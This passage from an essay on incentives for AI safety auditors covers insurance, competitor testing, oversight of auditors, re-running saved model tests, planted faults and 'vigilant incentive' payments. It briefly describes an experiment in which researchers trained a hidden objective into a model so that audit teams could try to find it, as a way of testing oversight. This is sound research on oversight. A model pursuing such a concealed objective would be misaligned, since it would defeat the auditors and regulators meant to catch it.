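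Weil accepts that insurance can't price such risks and suggests measures to supplement it. The law could require insurers to publish their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. All developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses, which would raise d by penalising mistakes before they led to a disaster. Weil also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and containment, reduce catastrophic risks too. This is plausible for a stolen model, but less so for a hidden fault that doesn't cause smaller losses first.

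Rival developers could also have a reason to look for faults. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) studies companies that test each other's products in the hope of getting them blocked from sale. It finds that a regulator's own tests can discourage competitors from testing and so reduce compliance. Relying on competitors works best when there is a moderate number of them, with strong brands and high quality. AI developers may fit that description, but they can test only the models their rivals have released, because no developer would give a competitor access to an unreleased one.

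### An inspector for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to audit the auditors, modelled on the American accounting board. It would make careless work more likely to be discovered and increase what the auditor loses when it is.

Weil doubts that governments could supervise private verifiers well. They would need technical expertise to second-guess the verifiers' judgements, and the reason for using private verifiers was that governments lacked that expertise. The objection is serious but may be too strong, because reviewing a few audits takes fewer experts than carrying out all of them.

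Tests of an AI model can be easier to re-check than pollution readings. In Gujarat, the pollution could change between the audit and the back-check, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model, so an inspector can repeat the same tests months later. If the auditor recorded every test, any difference in the results would need an explanation. Interviews and judgements about a company's safety culture are much harder to repeat.

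### Planting faults in AI systems

An inspector who repeats an audit may miss the same fault as the auditor. Planted faults avoid this problem because the principal already knows the right answer. By the c/b rule, an auditor with a bonus of 10 has reason to check only if at least one report in ten is false, so a principal with 20 true reports a year would need to add two or three with planted faults.

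Seth and Sankarapu describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with tools for examining the model's internal workings did much better than one without access to the data. The test therefore measured the teams' methods as well as their effort. Methods matter more in AI audits than in accounting, because even a diligent AI auditor may lack one that can find the fault.

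However, realistic plants are hard to make. The principal would need the developer's help to train a faulty copy of an advanced model, and the developer could warn the auditor. An objective that researchers deliberately train into a model may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident. And nobody can invent an AI company the way an authority can invent a factory, so plants can test how an auditor examines models or records but not how well it judges a whole organisation.

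### Paying auditors unless they miss something

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Both eyes open*, propose a *vigilant incentive*, in which the government pays every auditor and takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour.

In one model, careful auditing costs an auditor 1 unit more than careless auditing and detects unsafe companies 60 per cent of the time. Careless auditing detects nothing. AI companies see which kind of auditor they face and then decide whether to be safe. If auditors are paid a bounty for catching unsafe companies, a careful auditor loses money, however large the bounty is. Companies behave safely when they see that the auditor is careful, so the auditor has no unsafe companies to catch.

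With a vigilant incentive of 1.2, a careful auditor whose client behaves safely keeps the payment and earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. A careless auditor's client is unsafe, so the government takes the payment back and the auditor earns nothing. Simulations in which auditors and companies imitate their more successful peers also produce many careful auditors, although some careless ones remain.

The result depends on companies seeing the auditor's effort. In the emissions example, suppose the authority takes back a payment of 10 after every missed lie. If owners can't see the auditor's effort, this works like a bonus of 10 for finding a lie, as damages would, and owners still lie 44 per cent of the time. If owners could see the checking rate before reporting, the auditor would check just over a fifth of clean reports, keep everyone honest and keep all the payments. Vigilant incentives therefore work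 much better alongside measures that make effort visible, such as published test records.

The payment is also small because, in the model, every company that would respond to a careful auditor behaves unsafely when it faces a careless one. If only one system in 200 were dangerous, a careless auditor would rarely lose the payment, so the payment would again have to exceed 200 to make checking worthwhile.

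Bova and colleagues add several cautions. The effect is weaker with about 10 AI companies than with 50, and there are even fewer leading developers. The government must be able to discover what auditors missed, which is hardest for faults that never cause visible harm. When the risks are actually low, the payments can slow useful development.

### When mission and reputation can replace the bonus

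Many of today's AI evaluators took the job because they worry about the technology. This concern can replace a bonus for finding problems, but whether it does depends on what exactly they care about.

An evaluator who cares about preventing harm values finding a real fault. If they think a missed fault could kill many people, that value may easily exceed 200 times the effort of a check, so this motive can lead them to check for rare dangers when money would not. But the motive weakens as the evaluator comes to trust the developer, just as the effect of a cash bonus does. It would also be sensible for a nonprofit with few staff to move them from a developer whose reports always prove true to one where it expects to find more faults.

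An evaluator who values careful work for its own sake at 1 or more will check even when they are sure the report is true. Full honesty can then last, because the evaluator doesn't need lies to make checking worthwhile. The call-centre employees who kept working when monitoring fell suggest that such people exist, although their employer could not assume that everyone was like them.

Reputation is less dependable as a motive for auditors. Bova and colleagues warn that if auditors earn trust mainly by exposing unsafe companies, reputation works like a bounty and stops motivating them when companies behave well. It can also encourage auditors to raise exaggerated alarms. A reputation for accuracy would be more useful, but the public can judge accuracy only if someone repeats the auditor's tests, plants faults for the auditor to find, or learns later what the auditor missed.

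Commitment to AI safety is most likely to be enough to make auditors check while the field is small, donors pay for the work and organisations can hire people who have that commitment. If laws required many more audits, commercial firms would probably do much of the work with staff who had more ordinary motives, and those firms would need a financial reason to check.
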